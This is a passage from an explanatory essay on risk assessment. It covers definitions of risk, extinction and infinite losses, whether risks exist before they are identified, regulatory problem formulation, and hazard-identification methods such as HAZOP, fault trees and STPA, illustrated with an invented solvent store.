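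It is harder to decide whether worry should count as an undesirable consequence. Fischhoff points out that people who worry about an accident suffer even if it never happens, and the stress can damage their health. If the assessor counts all the worry people feel, she will penalise a technology that frightens them for no good reason and favour one whose dangers nobody has noticed. If she counts only the worry that well-informed people would feel, she will leave out some real suffering.

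### Can a good outcome be a risk?

ISO 31000 counts a welcome surprise as a risk, while Guide 51 doesn't. There is a reasonable case for the wider definition. An analyst who advises both the tourist and the farmer needs one description of the weather, and a neutral definition lets her write it without taking sides. Firms also take most of their risks for gain, and a manager who hears only about possible losses may turn down a project that is well worth them.

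Investors have long used a measure of risk that rises with unexpectedly large profits as well as unexpectedly large losses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, economists including Harry Markowitz and James Tobin began using this measure, the standard deviation of an investment's returns, in the 1950s.

MacKenzie (2015), in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, notes that anyone who judged risk by standard deviation alone might prefer the certainty of gaining nothing to a gamble with only good outcomes. If a coin toss pays $100 for heads and $1,000 for tails, its standard deviation is $450. Getting nothing has a standard deviation of zero, so by this measure the coin toss is the risky option, although nobody can lose money on it. Investors avoid this mistake by also looking at the average. But then the standard deviation measures how unpredictable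 the investment is, and "risk" is a confusing name for that.

MacKenzie also describes a measure that counts only the outcomes below some target, t. For a list of outcomes xᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, it is

M = Σ pᵢ (t − xᵢ)^α, summed over the outcomes below t

When α is 1, M is the average shortfall, counting outcomes above the target as zero. A larger α gives extra weight to big shortfalls. With a target of zero, the coin toss has no risk. For someone who must find $500 for the rent by tonight, the sensible target is $500. Heads would leave him $400 short, so with α at 1 his risk is 0.5 × 400, or $200. As with the tourist and the farmer, the same outcome, winning $100, is good for someone with a target of zero and bad for someone who needs $500.

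For dangers to people, the better reason for leaving good outcomes out of the definition of risk is that they can cancel the bad ones. If one figure combines the savings from a cheaper solvent with the burns it causes, large enough savings will hide the burns. The wider definition doesn't require combining them, but it makes doing so seem natural. Fischhoff subtracts a technology's other costs from its benefits and keeps the result separate from its risks. A manager who does the same can still decide that the savings justify the danger, and the people in danger can see that she made that choice.

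### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

A hang-glider pilot decides to fly, enjoys the flight, and breaks her own leg if it goes wrong. In the solvent store, the manager decides, the owners take most of the profit, and the worker who fetches the drums gets burned if something goes wrong. The worker has at least taken the job and is paid a wage. A neighbour who breathes the vapour may have had no say in the decision and may gain nothing from it.

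If all three people faced the same probability of the same injury, their expected losses would be equal. Hansson accepts that such risks are arguably equal in size, but denies that this makes them equally acceptable. It matters whether I endanger myself or someone else to make my fortune. Dobell and Parson likewise think that governments may have different responsibilities for risks of similar size. They use an American National Research Council committee's list of seven classes of risk, which separates self-imposed risks from those that come from, for example, pollution, crime, nature or government policy.

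Dobell and Parson explain that cost-benefit analysts normally add up the gains and losses to society as a whole and ignore who receives them. If a cheaper solvent saves the owners $3 million a year and causes illness among the neighbours that the analyst values at $1 million, the net gain is $2 million. The owners could compensate the neighbours in full and still be better off, but the net gain is the same if they pay nothing.

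The sum does have one virtue, in that it counts a stranger's death as much as a director's. Fischhoff argues that this equal treatment is itself a moral position. It treats people who profit from a technology the same as those who don't, and people who helped set the policy the same as those who had no part in it.

If imposing a risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could stop anyone else from driving through town, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A right never to be exposed to danger would have the same effect. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how improbable a harm must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates a person's rights, but any particular number is hard to defend.

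The entry suggests starting from a right not to be exposed to risk and allowing exceptions for fair exchanges. For example, I may drive near you because you may drive near me. This works well for traffic, where most people both impose the risk and bear it, but less well for the factory, whose owners may live nowhere near it. The exchange then has to involve different risks and benefits, and the neighbours' exposure would be acceptable only as part of a fair system that works to their advantage. Somebody has to look at the neighbours separately to find out whether the system meets that condition.

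It also matters who chooses the definition. As Slovic puts it, "Whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution". The factory manager could choose the weights for the three solvents and then present the result as a technical finding. One protection is to publish a separate estimate for each harmful effect. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* describes this approach for people who think some injuries, or some victims, deserve special attention. MacKenzie warns that separate estimates don't show how to rank the options. Somebody still has to choose, but it will be harder to present that choice as a mere calculation.

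### When the loss is everyone

All these methods require someone to say how much worse one loss is than another. This is especially hard for human extinction, because there would be no survivors to compensate and people disagree about whether the loss includes everyone who would otherwise have been born.

If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, expected loss can't be used to tell which of two options is safer when both carry some chance of it. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a 1 in 10 chance of extinction has the same expected loss as a 1 in a trillion chance.

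Finite losses can cause the same problem if they have no upper limit. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing 2 units, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8, and so on without end. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite even though every possible loss is finite. An assessor who counts only the deaths of people now alive won't have this problem, because the number who can die is limited, but one who counts all future generations might.

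Refusing to put any finite value on extinction also conflicts with the continuity assumption in expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Under this assumption, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Let A be a gain of $100, B no change, and C extinction. Continuity then implies that she would accept some tiny chance of extinction to gain $100. Many people would say they wouldn't, and Dobell and Parson report that the assumption is controversial for certain extreme outcomes.

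Refusing to accept any chance of extinction is difficult in practice, though. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might turn all the natural water on Earth into polywater and destroy all life. Anyone who refused to accept any such chance would have had to stop the research because of one letter. Polywater turned out not to exist, but Hansson observes that if scientists had heeded the warning, they would not have tried to repeat the experiments, and we might still not know this.

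An assessor can avoid putting a number on how bad extinction is by ranking it above every other loss. She compares the options by their probability of extinction first, and considers other harms only to break a tie. This is sensible when one option is clearly more likely to kill everyone. But it means that a one-in-a-trillion difference in the probability of extinction outweighs a million certain deaths, and since precise estimates rarely tie, other harms would almost never count. She could treat differences below some threshold as ties, but she would have to choose the threshold.

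A fixed limit is easier to apply. A government might rule that no activity may carry more than a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction per year, and officials could enforce this without putting a value on humanity. But a hundred independent activities at the limit would together carry a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per year, or roughly 1% over a century. The government would need a limit on the total and a way to divide it among the activities. It would also have to justify choosing 1 in 1 million rather than 1 in 1 billion, which is hard to do without considering how bad extinction would be and what the activities are worth.

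Capping a severity scale has a different drawback. MacKenzie suggests that the top of a 100-point risk index could be the lowest level of risk that people consider unacceptable. This separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but if everything above that level also scores 100, a disaster that would kill a thousand people may get the same score as one that would kill everybody.

With a finite value, the assessor can make comparisons again. If she counts the roughly eight billion people now alive, a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year. If she also counts a trillion future people, the figure is more than a million. The result depends far more on the moral choice of whom to count than on anything she could measure. Using a finite value also commits her to a trade that some people will find appalling. On the first count, she should accept the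 1 in a million chance of extinction to prevent 8,001 certain deaths.

She doesn't always have to settle the moral question of whether future people count. Suppose a safety measure would remove that 1 in a million chance for a year, and the same money spent elsewhere would save 5,000 lives. The measure is worth buying even if she counts only people now alive, and counting future people strengthens the case. If the money would save 50,000 lives elsewhere, the decision depends on whether future people count, and she should tell the decision-maker that it does.

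## Must a problem be identified before its risk can be assessed?

Aven (2010) imagines a risk analyst in the 1970s estimating the probability that a diver on offshore oil projects will develop health problems from the work within 30 years. The evidence available at the time doesn't strongly suggest any harm, so the analyst estimates 1%. Many of the divers who actually did this work became severely ill.

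The divers may have been at risk in the 1970s, before anyone understood what the work could do to them, even if nobody could have assessed the risk without that understanding. People easily confuse the question of whether a risk exists with the question of whether anyone can assess it.

### Can a risk exist before anyone identifies it?

In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, the American sociologist Eugene Rosa (1998) based his account of risk on realism, the view that risks exist whether or not anybody knows about them. He defined a risk as a situation or event in which something people value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. The divers' health was at stake and nobody knew how things would turn out, so by this definition they were at risk from their first dive. *The logical status of risk* (Rosa, 2010) again describes risk as a state of the world that does not depend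 on anyone perceiving it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports him by suggesting that, in ordinary usage, risk is related to uncertainty partly as truth is related to belief. Something can be true although nobody believes it, and people can believe something false. Similarly, the walker who worries about a harmless grass snake is uncertain but not at risk, while the divers worried little but faced a serious risk.

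Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, object that if a risk is a state of the world, people cannot call it high or low, or compare the risks of two options. If the risk on an oil platform is the gas leak that may happen there, then a platform with an expected leak every ten years faces the same risk as one with an expected leak every thousand years, which is not how anyone in the industry talks about risk.

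A realist can answer that the risk exists before people measure it, just as a mountain has a height before anyone surveys it. Rosa did use probability to describe how uncertain an outcome is, as Aven acknowledges. But it is less clear that the divers' risk had a size before anyone estimated it. If a probability is somebody's degree of confidence, there was no existing figure for the analyst to find.

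Rosa's phrase "the outcome is uncertain" raises a similar difficulty, since an outcome has to be uncertain to somebody. Aven answers that nobody would dispute that the future is unknown, so this uncertainty doesn't depend on any one person. That is reasonable for the divers, but it doesn't help with the man in Los Angeles whose enemies put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, because they knew about the snake and he didn't. A realist would do better to say that the danger to him existed regardless of who knew about it, and that the uncertainty belonged to particular people.

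The main alternative to realism comes from the anthropologist Åsa Boholm and her colleague Hervé Corvellec. In *A relational theory of risk* (2011), they hold that a risk arises when somebody sees a "risk object" as a threat to an "object at risk", which is something that person values. Almost anything can take either role. Their 2015 paper, *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, mentions lightning, mobile phones and smoking among the possible risk objects, and life, money and companies among the things at risk. They also require a causal link between the two. A parent who points out that a phone mast stands next to a school hasn't made the mast a risk to the children until she also says how it could hurt them.

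The theory explains well why people with the same surroundings list different risks. A guard dog is a risk object to the postman and a safety measure to its owner, because they value different things and notice different features of the dog. But taken literally, the theory implies that the divers ran no risk until somebody connected diving with illness. An employer could then keep a site free of risk by forbidding anyone to investigate it, and a doctor who worked out what was wrong with the divers would have created a risk instead of discovering one.

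Boholm and Corvellec can reply that they set out to explain why and how something comes to be *considered* a risk. This is a good reply, but it removes most of the disagreement, since Rosa could accept the whole theory as an account of how people identify risks. *Risk, Danger, and Trust*, which proposes refinements to the theory, distinguishes dangerous relationships from risky ones. Using that distinction, someone could say that the divers were always in danger but were at risk only once somebody noticed. This is consistent, but anyone who wants to protect divers will then care about danger and have little use for "risk".

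A position between these two is more attractive. Donato and Barton argue in *An Ontological Analysis of Risk in Basic Formal Ontology* that a risk depends on what somebody wants, not on what anybody knows. In their example, Paul walks under an unstable ceiling. The risk is there whether or not he has noticed the cracks, and would be there even if he were asleep or in a coma. But it is a risk for him only because he doesn't want the ceiling to fall on him. For his enemy Vladimir, who would like to see him crushed, the same cracks are an opportunity.

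Donato and Barton therefore distinguish the ceiling's instability, which depends on how it was built, from the risk, which disappears when Paul leaves the room. This fits the earlier example of the tourist and the farmer, who agree about the weather but not about whether rain is a risk. It also sensibly implies that the divers were at risk, whatever anyone believed, because they wanted to stay healthy and diving could make them ill.

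Only the *estimate* of 1% depended on what people knew. The sociologist Michael Carolan says that statements of risk express knowledge, not what exists. Aven makes a similar distinction in a podcast from the University of Stavanger, where he accepts that the results of risk assessments are social constructions but denies that the concept of risk has to be one. So a risk can exist before anyone identifies it, but this leaves open whether anyone can assess it before then.

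### The argument for identifying the problem first

There is a simple argument that nobody can:

1. To assess a risk, somebody must judge how likely an event is and how bad it would be.
2. Nobody can judge how likely an event is without a description of the event.
3. To describe the event is to identify the problem.
4. So nobody can assess a risk before identifying the problem.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Safety and Risk*, lists four uses of "risk" that largely match Hansson's, and in all four, to talk about a risk is to talk about some event. A probability also has to be the probability of something in particular.

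The trouble is in the third premise, because "identifying the problem" can mean at least four things. In a solvent store they would be:

- **Naming the consequence to be avoided.** "We don't want anyone to die or get hurt in here."
- **Naming a hazard.** "There is solvent in those drums."
- **Describing the path from the hazard to the consequence.** "A seal could fail, the vapour could reach the motor, and the fire could burn whoever is inside."
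- **Confirming that the hazard is real.** "We tested the liquid, and it does burn."

People can often do some of these without the others. A doctor may know that workers are falling ill without knowing the cause, and a manager may know exactly what is in a drum without knowing what it does to people. The argument would be sound on all four readings only if every assessment needed all four, so each reading has to be tested separately.

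### Assessing a risk without naming a hazard

Mortality tables are the clearest example of a risk assessment that doesn't identify a hazard. They give the proportion of people of each age who die within a year. If 2 in 1,000 forty-year-olds do (an invented figure), an insurer can price a one-year policy for a forty-year-old without knowing whether she is more likely to die of cancer or in a car accident. The insurer is assessing the risk that she dies within the year, which is an adequate description of an event even though it leaves out the cause.

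Passengers do much the same when they rely on accident statistics. In the University of Stavanger podcast, Aven gives a typical figure of 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights on commercial airlines, and concludes that flying is safe. A passenger can accept this without listing the ways an aeroplane can crash. Aven says somebody still has to judge that the data are relevant. That judgement often requires thinking about causes. If an airline buys an aircraft with an untried wing design, for example, the old record applies only if the design doesn't introduce a new way to crash.

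Death records can reveal a danger that nobody has identified. Say 500 people work in a factory, and the mortality table predicts one death a year among them. One year seven of them die, with no obvious connection. If the factory were no more dangerous than anywhere else, the chance of seven or more deaths in a year would be about 1 in 12,000. The manager therefore has good evidence that something is wrong. She can also roughly estimate the added risk from the six extra deaths among 500 people, which is a little over 1% a year for each person. She should allow for chance, because in a country with 12,000 such factories, about one would have seven or more deaths by chance in an average year.

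So this assessor knows the consequence, its probability and who is exposed, but she hasn't identified the hazard or its path. She can't choose a remedy because she doesn't know whether to replace the solvent, test the drinking water or close the canteen. Her best options are broad ones, such as sending everyone home until she finds out more.

### Assessing a hazard that may not be real

A suspected poison is the reverse case, because somebody has named the hazard but it may be harmless. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 1983 National Academies report on how American agencies judge dangers to health, notes that whether a substance causes cancer is "theoretically a yes-no question". The data on people are rarely good enough to answer it, because the risk may be low, few people may have been exposed, and the disease may take decades to appear. Regulators therefore also use animal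 tests, quick laboratory tests, and comparisons between the molecule and known carcinogens.

The chapter also gives the strongest reason for not waiting until the hazard is confirmed, which is that the best evidence that a substance harms people comes from studies of people it has already harmed. An agency that insisted on this evidence would have to let a new substance onto the market and wait years to find out whether it made people ill.

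The assessor can express her doubt as a probability. Suppose animal tests lead her to think there is a 0.2 chance that a new vapour causes liver disease in people, and that if it does, it will cause 10 cases a year. The expected number is then 2 cases a year. If replacing the substance costs as much each year as the factory would spend to prevent one case, the factory should replace it now. Waiting three years for proof would save what the factory would spend to prevent three cases, but would lead to six cases on average. She should report the 0.2 and the 10 separately, because the true figure is either 0 or 10 cases a year.

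Some decision theorists would go further and say that no hazard is ever fully confirmed. Hansson describes the Bayesian ideal of rationality, on which a person gives every statement about the world a definite probability and never fully believes any of them. On that view, the solvent and the suspected vapour differ only in how probable the hazard is. Hansson explains that people instead treat some things as settled, which keeps their picture of the world simple enough to act on. An assessor who assigned probabilities to possibilities such as petrol not burning would never finish her work, and the extra effort wouldn't make anyone safer.

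The assessor therefore does not need to confirm the problem first, but she still needs a reason to put its probability at 0.2 rather than 0.002. If nobody has tested the vapour, she might start with the proportion of similar chemicals that have proved harmful, and she should expect the first test to change her estimate substantially.

### When does the path matter?

An assessor can sometimes also estimate a risk without describing the path from the hazard to the consequence, if she has enough records that connect the two. For example, researchers may find that people who work with a substance fall ill more often than others, years before anyone knows what it does inside the body.

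She needs the path once she goes beyond her records. The 1983 National Academies chapter shows this with animal tests. The largest study on record at the time used 24,000 animals, and its designers meant only to find the dose that raised the incidence of tumours by 1%. Regulators were often worried about much smaller risks, down to 1 in 100,000, at doses far below any that the animals received. Several mathematical curves fitted the animal data reasonably well but diverged at low doses. One showed no harm below some threshold, while another showed a surprisingly high risk even at tiny doses. No practicable experiment could show which curve was right. The chapter reports that most people in the field would reject the second curve anyway, because it is very hard to think of a biological mechanism that would produce it.

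That is knowledge about the path, and it lets the assessor settle something she could not settle from the data. She also needs such knowledge for a store that has never exploded. With no record of explosions to count, she has to estimate the risk from the steps that could lead to one, such as a leak, a failed fan and a spark. To put a number on a risk, then, she needs either records of similar cases or some idea of the path, and the weaker one is, the more she must rely on the other.

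### The one thing every assessment needs

The argument does hold for the remaining part of risk, the consequence. An assessor can estimate how likely a drum is to leak without any idea of what would count as harm, but she can't say whether the leak would matter. A leak probably wouldn't matter if the drum held water and stood on bare concrete.

The consequence can be very broad, however. The insurer needed only "somebody dies", and a manager with a room full of unlabelled drums can begin with "people nearby get hurt". The broader the consequence, the less the assessment will help her decide what to do, but she can still assess the risk.

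### How regulators order the steps

In practice, people have changed their minds about what should come first. The 1983 report, which many specialists call the Red Book, came from a committee of the National Research Council, the body that carries out studies for the National Academies. The committee concentrated on cancer and on four American agencies that regulate chemicals, medicines, food, workplaces and consumer products. It divided risk assessment into four steps, which are easy to follow for a factory where the workers breathe solvent vapour:

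1. **Hazard identification.** Can the vapour cause kidney disease at all?
2. **Dose-response assessment.** How much more often do people get the disease as they breathe more of it?
3. **Exposure assessment.** Who breathes how much, and for how long?
4. **Risk characterisation.** How many cases should the factory expect?

The calculation is short, but the figures that go into it are difficult to justify. Suppose each part per million of vapour in the air causes one extra case per 1,000 workers over a working life. If 40 workers breathe 10 parts per million and 200 breathe 1 part per million, the expected number of extra cases is 40 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 in the first group and 200 × 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 in the second, or 0.6 in all.

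Most engineers use "hazard identification" to mean searching for things that could go wrong. The Red Book committee used it more narrowly, to mean finding out whether a substance that somebody had already picked out does harm. An assessor could stop after this step if she found no harm, or if the agency chose to act without further analysis. The committee also said that an assessment should produce a judgement on whether there is a public-health problem and how large it is. In this scheme, confirming the problem is part of the assessor's job, so it can't be a condition for starting.

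Later schemes added a stage before these four. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) included this stage, called "problem formulation", in its 1998 guidance on ecological risk. It makes sense for ecology because someone who studies a polluted lake has to decide whether to protect the trout, the insects, the swimmers or the scenery, whereas someone who studies a carcinogen already knows that the consequence is cancer. CIIMAR's *Problem formulation*, a page from a Portuguese marine research centre, describes how assessors turn a general aim into something they can measure, such as how many of a species' eggs hatch. They also form preliminary hypotheses about why damage has happened or might happen, and plan how to analyse the data.

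EPA (2012) extended this order to human health. Its draft framework puts problem formulation before hazard identification, so the agency expects people to formulate a problem before they know whether the substance does any harm. This is reasonable if formulating a problem means deciding what to protect, from what, and for which decision, but it would make no sense if it meant confirming that the problem exists.

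### Why the order changed

*Science and Decisions* (2008), a report on the EPA's methods by a later National Research Council committee, makes the fullest case for the change. It kept the four steps of 1983 but put them inside a longer process. People first formulate the problem and list possible responses, then plan and carry out the assessment, and then decide what to do.

The committee blamed part of the trouble on a misreading of the Red Book. The Red Book separated assessing a risk from managing it, to protect scientists from officials who might pressure them for a convenient answer. Some readers took this to mean that assessors should know nothing about the decision their work would inform. According to the National Research Council, assessors in that position can't tell how much detail is enough, and may spend years on analyses that make no difference to the decision, or answer the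 wrong question. Environmental problems had also become more complicated, with many chemicals from many sources reaching the same community.

Both the old process and the new one start from what the committee calls a "signal" of potential harm, such as conditions that seem to threaten people's health. Under the old process, the assessor immediately asks how probable and how bad the harm is. Under the new one, people first ask what options there are for reducing the danger, including doing nothing, and what they would need to know to choose between them.

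Suppose two toxicologists disagree about how much kidney disease the factory's vapour will cause. One expects 0.02 cases a year and the other expects 0.2, and finding out who is right would take years of tests. Better fans would cost $9,000 a year and prevent 90% of the cases. If the factory values preventing a case at $1 million, the fans are worth buying when the expected number of cases is above 9,000 ÷ (0.9 × 1,000,000), or 0.01 a year. Both estimates are above that, so the manager can order the fans without waiting for the tests.

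If an assessment starts from the options, people may look only at the risks they already know how to reduce, or list only the remedies they like. The committee recognized this danger and asked for a wide range of options and for assessors to keep managers' preferences out of the calculations. Getting a wide range of options is the harder of the two, because a manager who does none of the calculations can still decide which ones are done. If she leaves a new solvent off the list, for example, no one will estimate how much safer it would be.

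Neither process helps much if there is no signal. The divers' employers could have followed either one faithfully and had little information to put into it. Engineers have methods for searching a design for hazards before there is any warning, but the regulators' schemes begin when somebody already suspects a problem.

### Isn't calling something a problem already an assessment?

A more awkward objection is that a suspicion is itself a kind of judgement about risk. A factory contains thousands of objects and substances. If the assessor chooses to study the solvent and ignores the floor polish, she must already think that the solvent is more likely to hurt someone, or would hurt them more. But the assessment was supposed to tell her that. If she needs an assessment to identify the problem, and must identify the problem before she can begin an assessment, it looks as though she can never begin.

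Boholm and Corvellec describe a case that shows how early people make these judgements. In 2007, Sweden's Rail Administration was planning a new stretch of double track near Trollhättan, and Boholm sat in on 23 of the planning meetings. At one of them, about 15 officials and consultants had to write every risk they could think of on sticky notes and grade each one red, yellow or green. Before starting, they asked whether to include risks that the Rail Administration couldn't influence, and whether heavy rain during construction counted as a risk for the planners. An official told them to focus on what the planning could influence.

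The notes eventually became a list of 125 risks. The official's answer about whose job something was had shaped that list before anyone started writing, but heavy rain is still a risk when another department is responsible for it.

The usual reply to the objection is that people go round the circle more than once. The assessor needs only a hunch to choose the solvent, which takes little work to form, and she can correct it using the results of her study. The circle would be an obstacle only if her first judgement had to be as good as her last. Both ISO's safety guide and *Science and Decisions* allow for repeated assessment. Under the guide, the assessor repeats her assessment after each attempt to reduce the risk. Under *Science and Decisions*, people check whether the finished assessment contains enough to tell the options apart, and they don't go on to the decision if it doesn't.

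Repeating the assessment can change the statement of the problem as well as the figures. Suppose the workers complain of headaches and the manager suspects the solvent. She measures the vapour and finds very little. She also finds that the headaches are worst in winter and in the office, where nobody uses solvent. She now suspects the boiler, and finds carbon monoxide leaking from its flue. Her first statement of the problem was wrong, but it gave her something to measure, and the measurements led her to a better one.

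This answers the objection that nobody can ever begin, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that the first hunch will leave things out. Suppose a factory uses 200 substances, 10 of which are dangerous. A quick screening picks out 40 for proper tests, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The tests will clear the 32 harmless substances, so including them only takes some extra time. The two dangerous substances that the screening missed won't be tested. However carefully the assessor works on her 40, she won't find those two unless something new draws her attention to them, and by then somebody may be ill. It therefore makes sense to start with a generous list and then be strict about what stays on it. Saying anything about the dangers that never reach the list is a separate and harder problem.

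### Problems that people have to work on before they can state them

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two planning theorists at Berkeley, thought that some problems do not suit this approach. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they contrasted "wicked" problems with the "tame" problems of chess players and mathematicians, who know exactly what would count as a solution. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information a planner needs to state it depends on how she thinks of solving it. By the time she can say what the problem is, she has largely decided what to do about it. In their example of poverty, a planner who sees the problem as a shortage of jobs has to study the economy, while one who sees it as a lack of skills has to study schools, which may lead her to health, housing and much else.

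If they are right, people can't finish formulating the problem before they start the assessment. The same difficulty arises in a town that floods. The problem could be that the dyke is too low, that people have built houses beside the river, or that farmers upstream drain their fields too fast. An engineer who accepts the first description will estimate how often the water comes over the dyke, while a planner who accepts the second will count the houses beside the river.

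Working on the problem can also change it. Say there are 500 houses behind the dyke, and it fails once in 50 years on average, so the town should expect 10 flooded houses a year. The town raises the dyke, and it then fails only once in 200 years on average. People feel safe and build until there are 3,000 houses behind it. The town should now expect 15 flooded houses a year. The engineer was right about how often the dyke would fail, but nobody had included the new houses in the problem, and it would have been hard to know how many to include until people started building them.

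Still, Rittel and Webber denied only that such problems have a *definitive* formulation, and an assessor can work with a provisional one. "Flooded houses per year" applies whether the remedy is a higher dyke, a ban on building or slower drainage upstream, and it would have shown that the town was worse off than before. As with the mortality table, she can begin with a broadly stated consequence without settling the cause or the remedy.

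This reply doesn't cover two cases. One is when the townspeople disagree about the consequence itself. If the safest plan is to move everyone uphill, some will count the loss of the old town as part of the harm, and others will consider only the houses that stay dry. The assessor can estimate both effects, but she can't use either estimate to decide what the problem is.

The other difficulty, which Rittel and Webber pointed out, is that a planner can't experiment freely with a wicked problem, because every serious attempt at a solution has effects she can't undo. The manager who suspected the solvent lost a few days and some money on measurements. If a town raises its dyke and then finds that it misunderstood the problem, families are already living in 2,500 new houses on the flood plain. The town can formulate the problem again, but the problem will have changed, and those families will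 bear the consequences of its mistake.

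## How are hazards identified, and how much do the methods miss?

The town learned what was wrong with its dyke by building behind it. Engineers who design a chemical plant or a reactor want to find the dangers before anyone is exposed to them, so they search the design. Their methods prompt people to ask questions they might not otherwise think of. The questions start from a different place in each method, which affects what an analyst is likely to miss.

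### HAZOP: asking how each part could go wrong

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what each part of a plant is supposed to do. Engineers at ICI, a British chemical company, developed it in the 1960s. A small team that includes designers and operators goes through the drawings section by section. For each section they write down its intended function, then combine quantities such as flow or pressure with guide words such as "none", "more" and "reverse". Each combination describes a deviation from that function. The team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough.

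Suppose the factory manager decides to pump solvent from the storeroom to the workshop. The intention is that the pipe carries solvent from a drum to a tank in the workshop at two litres a minute. A HAZOP team might write:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No flow | The drum is empty | The pump runs dry and overheats |
| More | Too much pressure | Someone shuts the valve at the workshop end | A joint leaks, and the pump keeps feeding the leak |
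| Reverse | Solvent flows back | The pump stops, and the tank stands higher than the drum | The drum overflows |
| Other than | The wrong liquid in the pipe | A worker connects the wrong drum | The liquid eats through the seals |

The team can begin without probabilities or a list of hazards, but it needs fairly detailed drawings and an agreed intention for every part. By the time those exist, the design may be expensive to change.

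A HAZOP team will easily miss harm from a plant that works as intended. If the pipe delivers exactly two litres a minute to an open tank, and the workers breathe the vapour all day, there is no deviation to discuss. The team usually considers one deviation at a time, so it can overlook two that are dangerous only in combination. It may also never discuss things that aren't on the drawings, such as the forklift truck's route past the pipe.

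### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a single unwanted event, and the analyst works backwards to its causes. For the solvent store, the event might be "vapour ignites". This needs vapour in the air *and* something to ignite it, so the analyst joins those two causes with an "and" gate. Vapour builds up if solvent escapes and the fan has stopped. Solvent escapes if a seal fails *or* a worker spills some, so those two causes meet at an "or" gate. She continues until she reaches events for which she can find or estimate a frequency. If solvent escapes twice a year, the fan is off on a quarter of those occasions, and something ignites the vapour on a fifth of the occasions that remain, she should expect 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1 fires a year. (All the figures for the store are invented.)

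An event tree runs forwards from one event to its possible consequences. After a fire starts, for example, the alarm works or fails, and then the sprinklers work or fail, which gives four outcomes. If there are 0.1 fires a year, and the alarm fails in 10% of them and the sprinklers in 5%, the analyst might expect both to fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005 fires a year. But if every sprinkler failure comes from a fault in a circuit that the alarm shares, both will fail in 5% of fires, and the correct figure is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 fires a year, ten times higher.

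The best-known use of both trees is the *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the work. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he hoped to estimate the overall risk by adding up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. The NRC later asked seven specialists, including critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), found the logic of the trees sound, but estimated that a real reactor could have billions of paths through them. Analysts have to leave out most of these, and can leave out something important. The trees are also better suited to parts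 that either work or fail than to a valve that may leak or a fire that may vary in size and duration.

Lewis and colleagues criticized how the study handled failures with a shared cause, writing that the arbitrariness of one calculation "boggles the mind". In one type of reactor, operators stop the reaction by inserting control rods, and the study estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, the figure is one in a million. The study took the geometric mean of the two, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher, and there was no good reason to prefer either.

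An analyst starts a fault tree with an event she wants to avoid, and an event tree with an event that could lead to harm. Either way, she must already have thought of that event. If nobody thinks of kidney disease as a possible result of working in the store, nobody will build a fault tree for it.

### STPA: starting from what nobody wants to lose

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because she thought analysts were paying too much attention to broken parts. In her view, accidents also happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly, or when the person or device in control is mistaken about what is going on. She uses "hazard" for a dangerous state of the whole system, not for a source of harm such as solvent. An STPA of the solvent store would have four steps:

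1. **Losses and hazardous states.** The losses are injury to people and damage to the building. One hazardous state is a room full of flammable vapour.
2. **The control structure.** The analyst draws who or what controls the system, and what information comes back to them. Here a worker controls the fan, and a vapour detector tells him when he needs it.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** She asks when it would be dangerous to give a command, to fail to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. The worker might leave the fan off while pouring, or switch it off before the vapour has cleared. If the fan isn't sparkproof, switching it on in a room already full of vapour could start the fire.
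4. **Causes.** She asks why anyone would do these things. Perhaps the detector is on the ceiling, while the vapour is heavier than air and collects near the floor. The worker sees a reading of zero and reasonably turns the fan off.

Nothing breaks in that last scenario. A HAZOP team or a careful fault-tree analyst could also find it, but only if someone thought to ask what the worker believed, a question an STPA analyst has to ask.

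An analyst can begin STPA earlier than HAZOP, because she needs only the losses and a rough idea of who will control what. She can add detail as the design develops. But she can't derive a hazardous state from a loss without knowing how the two are connected. An STPA of diving in the 1970s could have started with "divers lose their health", but an analyst who didn't know what the work did to the body might still have left out the hazardous state that mattered. She can also leave someone out of the control structure, such as the contractor who services the fan. And STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so she may finish with several hundred possible causes and little indication of which to deal with first.

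### Seven teams and one ammonia store

One way to test these searches is to give several teams the same plant to assess. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes ASSURANCE, a European exercise that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams, from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator, assessed a real ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and trucks. The organisers disguised the surroundings and invented a denser population nearby, so that differences between the teams would show up.

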